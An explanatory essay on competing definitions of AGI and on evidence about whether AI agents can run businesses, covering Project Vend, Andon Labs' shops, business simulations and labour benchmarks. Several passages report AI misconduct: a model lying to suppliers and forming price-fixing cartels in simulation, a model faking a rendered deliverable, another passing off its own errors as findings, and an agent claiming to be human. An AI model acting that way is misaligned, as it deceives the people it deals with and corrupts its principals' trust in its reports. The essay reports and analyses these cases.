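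Google DeepMind's framework appeared on 16 March 2026, the day Huang gave his keynote at GTC. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides intelligence into ten parts, called faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

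They propose to measure an AI in three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an outside organisation should check the results.
2. Give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system beats.

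The third stage produces a profile instead of a single score. This matters because an average can hide a serious weakness. A system that beat 99% of people on nine faculties but only 30% on memory would average about 92%, even though most people would remember things better than it did.

Kahn reads the framework as setting the bar for AGI at the human median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues more cautiously say that such a system would probably do well in many real situations, but that even one in the 99th percentile on everything would need further study before anyone drew conclusions.

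The framework doesn't yet support a verdict on Huang's claim. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for help filling the gaps. If the people who popularised the term didn't think adequate tests existed in March 2026, nobody could have used such tests to show that AGI had arrived.

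François Chollet, another AI researcher, thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, not what it already knows. His ARC-AGI-3 test, also launched in March, puts an AI in an unfamiliar environment where it has to work out the goal by exploring. Scores can depend heavily on the set-up. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one used by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

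Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its tools, which favours the higher score. They acknowledge the drawback that the same model then seems more intelligent whenever somebody builds better software around it. If OpenAI designed its harness for this sort of puzzle, some of the credit belongs to its engineers. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence wasn't there yet.

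### Definitions based on work and money

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system can do, not on how it thinks or whether it has a good memory. It is very demanding, because "most" covers nursing, building, teaching and management as well as programming, and "highly autonomous" rules out systems that need constant supervision. AI had clearly not reached this level in March.

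According to a report that Kahn cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a stranger definition in 2023, describing AGI in their contract as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was nowhere near that in March either. In 2025 it reportedly made $13 billion in revenue and still used up $8 billion in cash. A profit target is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. A brilliant AI could lose money because its rivals charge less, and companies have made more than $100 billion from products that aren't intelligent.

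Fridman's definition is also economic and has a similar weakness. Most intelligent people could never build a billion-dollar company, so an AI could match them in every way and still fail the test. Under Huang's reading of "run", a system could also pass with one lucky success while lacking abilities that most people have.

The economist Basil Halperin proposes looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. If people expect to be much richer in a few years, they have less reason to save now and businesses want to borrow more to invest, which pushes rates up. Roytburg reports Halperin's rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors believed some AI executives' predictions of 10% growth, real rates would be close to 10%.

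Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only part of the rise to AI spending. He also mentions research by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin takes this to mean that the releases disappointed investors.

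This is useful evidence about what investors expect, but weaker evidence about AI itself. Investors could be slow to notice a real AGI, or they could expect laws, power shortages and cautious managers to delay its effects. Share prices are even harder to interpret. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after the Fridman interview and 2% on the first trading day after the September post. Shares in CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15% that same day.

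### How the models of December measure up

By December 2026 the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both well ahead of anything available in March. The year's most remarkable achievement was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which was done with AI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. It concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which are closely connected to the pattern of the prime numbers.

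The proof is very strong evidence against the idea that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. But it counts for surprisingly little under most definitions of AGI:

| Definition | Models of March 2026 | Models of December 2026 | Does the Riemann proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel's book: solves many kinds of problems and learns new ones | Arguably met | A stronger case, though learning is still in doubt | Yes, it was a new and very hard problem |
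| Huang in 2023: competitive with a normal person on many tests | Met for most written tests | Met more comfortably | No, it is far beyond any normal person's test |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in all ten areas | Very unlikely, given GPT-5's 57% seven months earlier | Still doubtful, mainly because of memory | No, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics |
| Burnell and colleagues: a profile across ten faculties | Unknown | Unknown | Only for reasoning and problem solving |
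| OpenAI's charter: better than people at most valuable work | Not met | Not met | Very little, since few people do mathematical research for a living |
| Fridman: can build a company worth over $1 billion | Huang offered only a hypothetical | Depends on how agents perform in real businesses | No |

The Riemann proof has more to do with superintelligence, which Kahn describes as AI smarter than all humans combined. AI has proved something that no person had managed to prove in more than 160 years. It may have surpassed people in mathematics before matching them in other fields, because models don't develop abilities in the order people do. An ordinary adult can't prove the Riemann hypothesis but can learn a new job over several months without forgetting what they learned in the first week.

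The December entries are estimates, because the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues has no scores for the newer models. Better memory could change the result under their definition quite quickly. OpenAI's definition would take longer to satisfy, even if the models kept improving at the same speed, because so much paid work involves physical skill.

### The case for calling it AGI, and the case against

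In September, some of Huang's supporters relied on his authority. Hunter Horsley, who runs a cryptocurrency company, called him the "most credible referee". The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, because Nvidia supplies OpenAI and had invested $30 billion in it in February.

A better argument for Huang is that people keep changing the test. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge couldn't tell it from a person in a written conversation. Today's models hold such conversations easily, and researchers have moved on to other tests. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves complain that the criteria for AGI shift whenever AI masters something new. In the early 2000s "general" meant the opposite of "narrow", and a single model that can write software, discuss a poem, explain a medical scan and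 help with new mathematics is not narrow.

It may also be unfair to demand every human ability of AGI. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human thinking probably won't matter for artificial systems. If an agent can look up its notes in a fraction of a second, its owner may not care that it lacks a human-like memory. On this view, the agent should be judged by whether the whole system gets the work done.

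But critics can accept that question and still answer no. Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 succeeded in transferring his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he spent three hours "babysitting it". This is weak evidence, since it was one attempt with a model older than Astra, but it illustrates what the critics mean. A well-educated adult could finish the task alone, though they would find it boring.

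Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, have turned the idea of a well-educated adult into ten challenges. Two of them, laughing at the right moments in a film and learning a new video game within a few hours, are good tests because ordinary people can do both without special training. Writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar is a much less fair test, since hardly any well-educated adults could do it.

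TechSpot made a different criticism in March. Three days before the Fridman interview came out, Huang had said on the All-In Podcast that he would be "deeply alarmed" if his engineers weren't spending enough on AI tools. TechSpot thought this implied that AI still needs a lot of human guidance, which would conflict with his claim that it had reached human level. The conflict is fairly mild, because companies guide their smartest employees too.

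The more serious problem is that Huang's argument for AGI in March relied on a simple app, a huge audience and a business that soon closed. It didn't depend on any of the abilities that supporters can now point to, and he didn't mention the range of subjects that models had mastered or their results on human tests. In September, Roytburg asked Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, whether GPT-6 Astra could build a billion-dollar company. Luria sensibly replied that in theory it could, but until somebody sees one person do it with an AI model, or an agent do it alone, "it's a hypothetical."

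## Can AI agents start, grow and run a business?

AI agents can now do much of the work of opening a small business, such as choosing stock, hiring staff and arranging permits, although people have still supplied the money and signed the lease. Agents are much worse at running a business. Lex Fridman's test is whether an AI can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and no publicly known case as of December 2026 comes close.

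### Project Vend, the office shop

Much of the real-world evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models by putting them in charge of businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lasted about a month.

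The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, its tools included web search, a place to keep notes, control over prices and a way to talk to customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

Claudius started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800. Employees talked it into discounts, and into stocking tungsten cubes that it then sold at a substantial loss. Someone offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost about $15 online, but Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

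For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer Claude models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to approve the shopkeeper's plans. According to The Decoder, discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved, and the shop began to make money.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the better models, because so much else changed too. One helpful change was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before it promised a customer anything. Seymour Cash seems to have helped less, since it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. An AI manager built on a similar model to its staff is likely to share their weaknesses, in this case a strong tendency to please.

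Anthropic's employees were also fairly gentle customers. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). It gave away a PlayStation, among other things, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A normal shop has fewer customers who try to make it lose money, but an online business run by an AI would probably attract some.

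### Starting: a boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to physical businesses open to the public. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and one called Mona runs Andon Café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) describes each as a team of agents, with a lead agent acting as chief executive and others handling purchases, customer messages and deliveries. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says there are no human "decision-makers", though people do the physical work.

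The AI agent Luna received $100,000 and a store on a three-year lease, with the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna designed the store and chose what to sell, including the word game Bananagrams and several books about AI, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. When an Axios reporter visited for *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the human store lead was greeting customers and restocking shelves, while Luna set prices and dealt with suppliers.

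Mona's work on the café is the best evidence that an agent can handle the paperwork. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Andon Labs sent Mona the lease, and the agent turned it into a prioritized list of tasks. The urgent ones included registering a food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Within days, Mona was advertising for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and it rejected applicants it thought underqualified for specialty coffee. It hired two baristas, whom it now manages over Slack.

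This is impressive, and few people would have expected it of the model that sold tungsten cubes at a loss a year earlier. But a founder first has to find a business worth starting, and Andon Labs had already done that. It chose to open a boutique and a café, found the premises and put up the money. Its reputation also made landlords, applicants and journalists take an AI's emails seriously. An unknown person's OpenClaw agent would have none of these advantages.

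People have also opened millions of businesses like these two, so a model's training data includes a great deal about what to do. Fridman asked for a technology company that innovates. Building the software for one is probably easier for an agent than opening a café, because it can write and test code without waiting for a landlord. Deciding which software people will pay for is harder, and neither the boutique nor the café tests whether an agent can do that.

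### Growing: the café's first month

AP's *The barista is human* (2026) described the café on 11 May, about four weeks after it opened. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, oversaw almost everything except making and serving the coffee.

PYMNTS ran a headline saying that business boomed, based on more than $4,000 in revenue in 14 days. Some of that came from deals that Mona made itself. One customer paid $952 for 300 QR codes to give away, each good for a free cup of coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments fell within the 14 days, they made up nearly a third of the revenue, and the rest came to about $195 a day. That would hardly cover two baristas' wages, even before rent.

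AP (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Futurism gives the original budget as $21,000, so the café had used up more than $16,000.

That probably wasn't as bad as it looks, because a new café has to pay for a lot before it opens. If the $13,000 deposit came out of the same budget, it accounts for most of the spending, and tenants usually get a deposit back. The $195 a day is more worrying.

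Publicity makes even that number hard to interpret. People visit the café and the boutique partly because an AI runs them, and a start-up that pays to put its name on a pastry may be paying for a mention in the news. Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote after 13 days, similarly argues that people who come once for the novelty will return only for quality. Luna reported growing revenue, arrangements to sell local artists' work on consignment and a new book club. A shop's own blog is a poor source on its performance, whether a person or a model writes it, but the book club is a sensible way to get people to return.

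Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, though they expected AI models in general to improve a lot.

None of this is on the scale Fridman had in mind. At $4,000 a fortnight, the café would take in about $104,000 a year. Even at a generous valuation of ten times annual sales, it would take nearly 1,000 such cafés to make a company worth $1 billion. Neither agent has had to raise any money, since Andon Labs supplied it.

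### Running: eggs, gloves and candles

Claudius's main weakness was giving things away, while Luna and Mona have been more prone to buying too much. Luna ordered too many candles and made mistakes with the staff rota. Mona ordered thousands of rubber gloves for a café with a handful of workers.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes more of Andon Labs' examples. In the first week Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

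A likely reason is that the agent knows the café only through messages, orders and files. A human manager would see that there is no stove and that gloves are piling up in the corridor. Better cameras and stock records might fix much of this without a more capable model. For now, the café depends on baristas to notice the mistakes and report them, so they do some of the managing.

These errors are funny because they cost little. The same habits would quickly use up the cash of a company with a hundred suppliers, and it might have nobody on site to notice the mistakes.

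### What the simulations add

A real café produces only one result and takes a long time to do so, while a simulation that Andon Labs also runs can repeat a whole year many times. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, haggling with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs.

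Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year selling snacks. Epoch AI says even the top models earn only a small fraction of that. The estimate isn't a record of what people actually earned, so an ordinary person might also fall well short.

An agent can make money by behaving badly, so a higher balance doesn't always mean better management. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. When Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

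Models have not improved steadily from one release to the next. Andon Labs saw this sort of deception in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, found it had largely gone in Opus 4.8, and then saw it return in Fable 5. Claudius was too lenient to run a shop, while Fable 5 was ruthless enough that a real owner could be prosecuted for what it did. Some of this behaviour may occur because the models recognise that they are in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt, but an owner would be unwise to assume they would behave better in a real business.

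ORGWorld, a newer test, put 18 models through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities kept changing and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models stayed below 20%.

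Fable 5.2's result is good for a day and poor for a month. If each day were independent, the chance of completing five in a row would be

0.696^5 ≈ 0.16

or about 16%. For 20 working days it would be less than one in a thousand. Real companies survive plenty of bad days, so this doesn't mean that an agent would ruin one within a month. It does mean that somebody would have to find and repair what went wrong on roughly six days out of 20, and in Fridman's test that somebody would have to be another agent.

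### Can agents do work that clients would pay for?

A company also needs a product that customers accept. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether AI can do acceptable work on real freelance jobs, such as designing a ring, animating an advert or drawing a floor plan. The Decoder describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

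When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Many articles give 16.1% for Fable 5 instead. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (roughly "The big ranking of AI at work", 2026) explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. The two percentages fit 35 successes out of 218 and later 38 out of 240. Fable 5 is no longer the newest model, so the current best score would probably be higher.

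That is a sixfold rise in less than a year, but about five jobs in six still fail. One of the failures was also dishonest. Asked for a 3-D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 made a crude model and then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture.

A company run entirely by agents would need one of them to catch problems like that. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge reported a 17.9% success rate for GPT-5.5's work, while human judges had found 6.25%. The Center says that checking such work properly requires opening it in professional software and inspecting it, which is what these agents are worst at. Seymour Cash had a similar problem in Anthropic's shop.

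Other tests give very different impressions, depending on the work and on how strictly they grade it:

| Test | Type of work | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video, audio, architecture and data work | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI, October | 11 tasks from a research organisation | 65% of requirements met (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, corporate law and consulting | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
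| DAYJOB: Tax | 50 professional tax assignments | 10.8% of attempts passed (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

The APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, whose tasks take people several hours. The tax result, from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, is directly relevant to running a company because every company has to deal with tax. Agents had to review clients' records, find problems the clients had missed and meet at least 95% of the requirements. That threshold is high, but errors in a mostly correct tax return can still lead to a fine.

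The research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, and a person would have to find and fix the mistakes.

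In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A manager who makes the same mistake with sales figures might cancel a good product that sold poorly only because the payment page was broken.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with the latest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of general ability. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now leave part of that work to AI. Models may become reliable at other tasks too, one at a time. A company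 can benefit each time that happens, but an agent working alone has to be good enough at all of the tasks.

### Are agents in China earning money?

Huang told Fridman that people in China were already having their claws look for work and earn money. People probably did try this, given the queues to install OpenClaw that spring. But Huang named nobody and gave no earnings, so his remark is evidence that people were enthusiastic, not that they made money.

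The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of what such an agent could make. Its projects were worth an average of $600 each. Suppose that an agent takes on jobs like these at random, and that clients pay only for work as good as a professional's:

| Model | Success rate | Average income per job attempted | Most the test allowed it to spend per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
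| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If every job used its full allowance, none of these agents would make a profit. Most jobs cost less than that, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that agents would rarely reach them. So an agent might make a little money, especially if its owner picked work that AI does well. But it would fail five jobs for every success, and with so many unhappy clients it would have trouble getting hired on any site that shows reviews.

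Some people in China earned money from the OpenClaw craze through conventional businesses. MIT Technology Review reported in March that Feng Qingyang, a young software engineer in Beijing, had begun charging people to install OpenClaw for them. He soon had more than 100 employees and had filled about 7,000 orders at roughly $34 each, or close to $240,000 in all. His need for that many employees may indicate that OpenClaw could not reliably start and run a business by itself.

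### One-person companies

Technology executives have been predicting a billion-dollar company with a single employee for some years. Sam Altman said in 2024 that he and other chief executives had a betting pool on when it would happen. Such a company would pass Fridman's test only if the AI was in charge. Two well-known cases show how much it matters who is in charge.

Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started Base44 on his own. It lets people build apps by describing them to an AI. About six months later, in June 2025, the website company Wix bought it for $80 million, which is 8% of Fridman's $1 billion threshold. The price is reliable because Wix is a listed company and had to disclose it to shareholders. Base44 had about eight employees by the time of the sale. Shlomo had the idea, built the product with help from AI and negotiated the sale.

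Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, has far larger sales. The New York Times reported in April 2026 that it took in $401 million in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026, with a staff of two, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother. The $1.8 billion was a sales forecast, not a valuation, though some readers took the report to mean that Medvi was the first one-person billion-dollar company. Medvi is privately owned, so it doesn't have to publish audited accounts.

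Gallagher used AI to write code, make advertisements and answer customers. Other companies provided the doctors, pharmacies and deliveries, and their many employees don't appear in Medvi's headcount. US regulators had also sent the company a warning letter about its marketing. Medvi shows that two people with AI tools and good contractors can sell a great deal, provided one of them decides what to sell and takes responsibility for the advertising.

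Andon Market and Andon Café are nearly the reverse. An agent does make the daily decisions at both, but the businesses are tiny. Nobody has yet put an agent in charge of a large company, and in September the analyst Gil Luria still called the idea hypothetical.

### Who owns an agent's company, and who is liable?

An AI agent isn't a person in law, so it can't own shares, hold property or be sued. A company is a legal person, but Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires all of a corporation's directors to be human, and Britain requires at least one to be. The app stores also require a developer account in the name of a person or a registered organisation, so Huang's imaginary claw couldn't have put its 50-cent app on sale by itself.

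Contracts are easier, because under the electronic-transactions law that nearly every US state has adopted, a program can make a contract that binds whoever was using it, even if no person looked at the contract. Mona can therefore order 120 eggs, and Andon Labs has to pay for them. Andon Labs also signed the three-year lease for the boutique in San Francisco, according to blooloop's *Andon Market*, so the landlord will bill Andon Labs if Luna runs out of money in the first year.

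Owners can't avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission.

So somebody else bears the consequences when an agent doesn't know the law. During Project Vend's second phase, Claudius was ready to agree a price for a large quantity of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Fable 5's cartels would be far more serious outside a simulation, because price fixing is a crime in the United States and companies can be fined heavily for it.

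An AI could still pass Fridman's test, since he asked whether it could run a company, not whether it could own one. A human director could sign whatever the agent decided. But few sensible people would accept that job at a billion-dollar company, because a director who never questions anything can be personally liable for neglecting their duties.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a legal loophole already allows a program to control a company with no human owners. Someone could set up a limited liability company in the United States, write into its founding agreement that it must do whatever a particular program decides, and then leave. Many states dissolve such a company if it has no members for 90 days, so Bayern suggested setting up two that own each other. Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept this arrangement. Even if one did, the companies would still be liable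 for their debts and crimes, but there might be nobody to send to prison.
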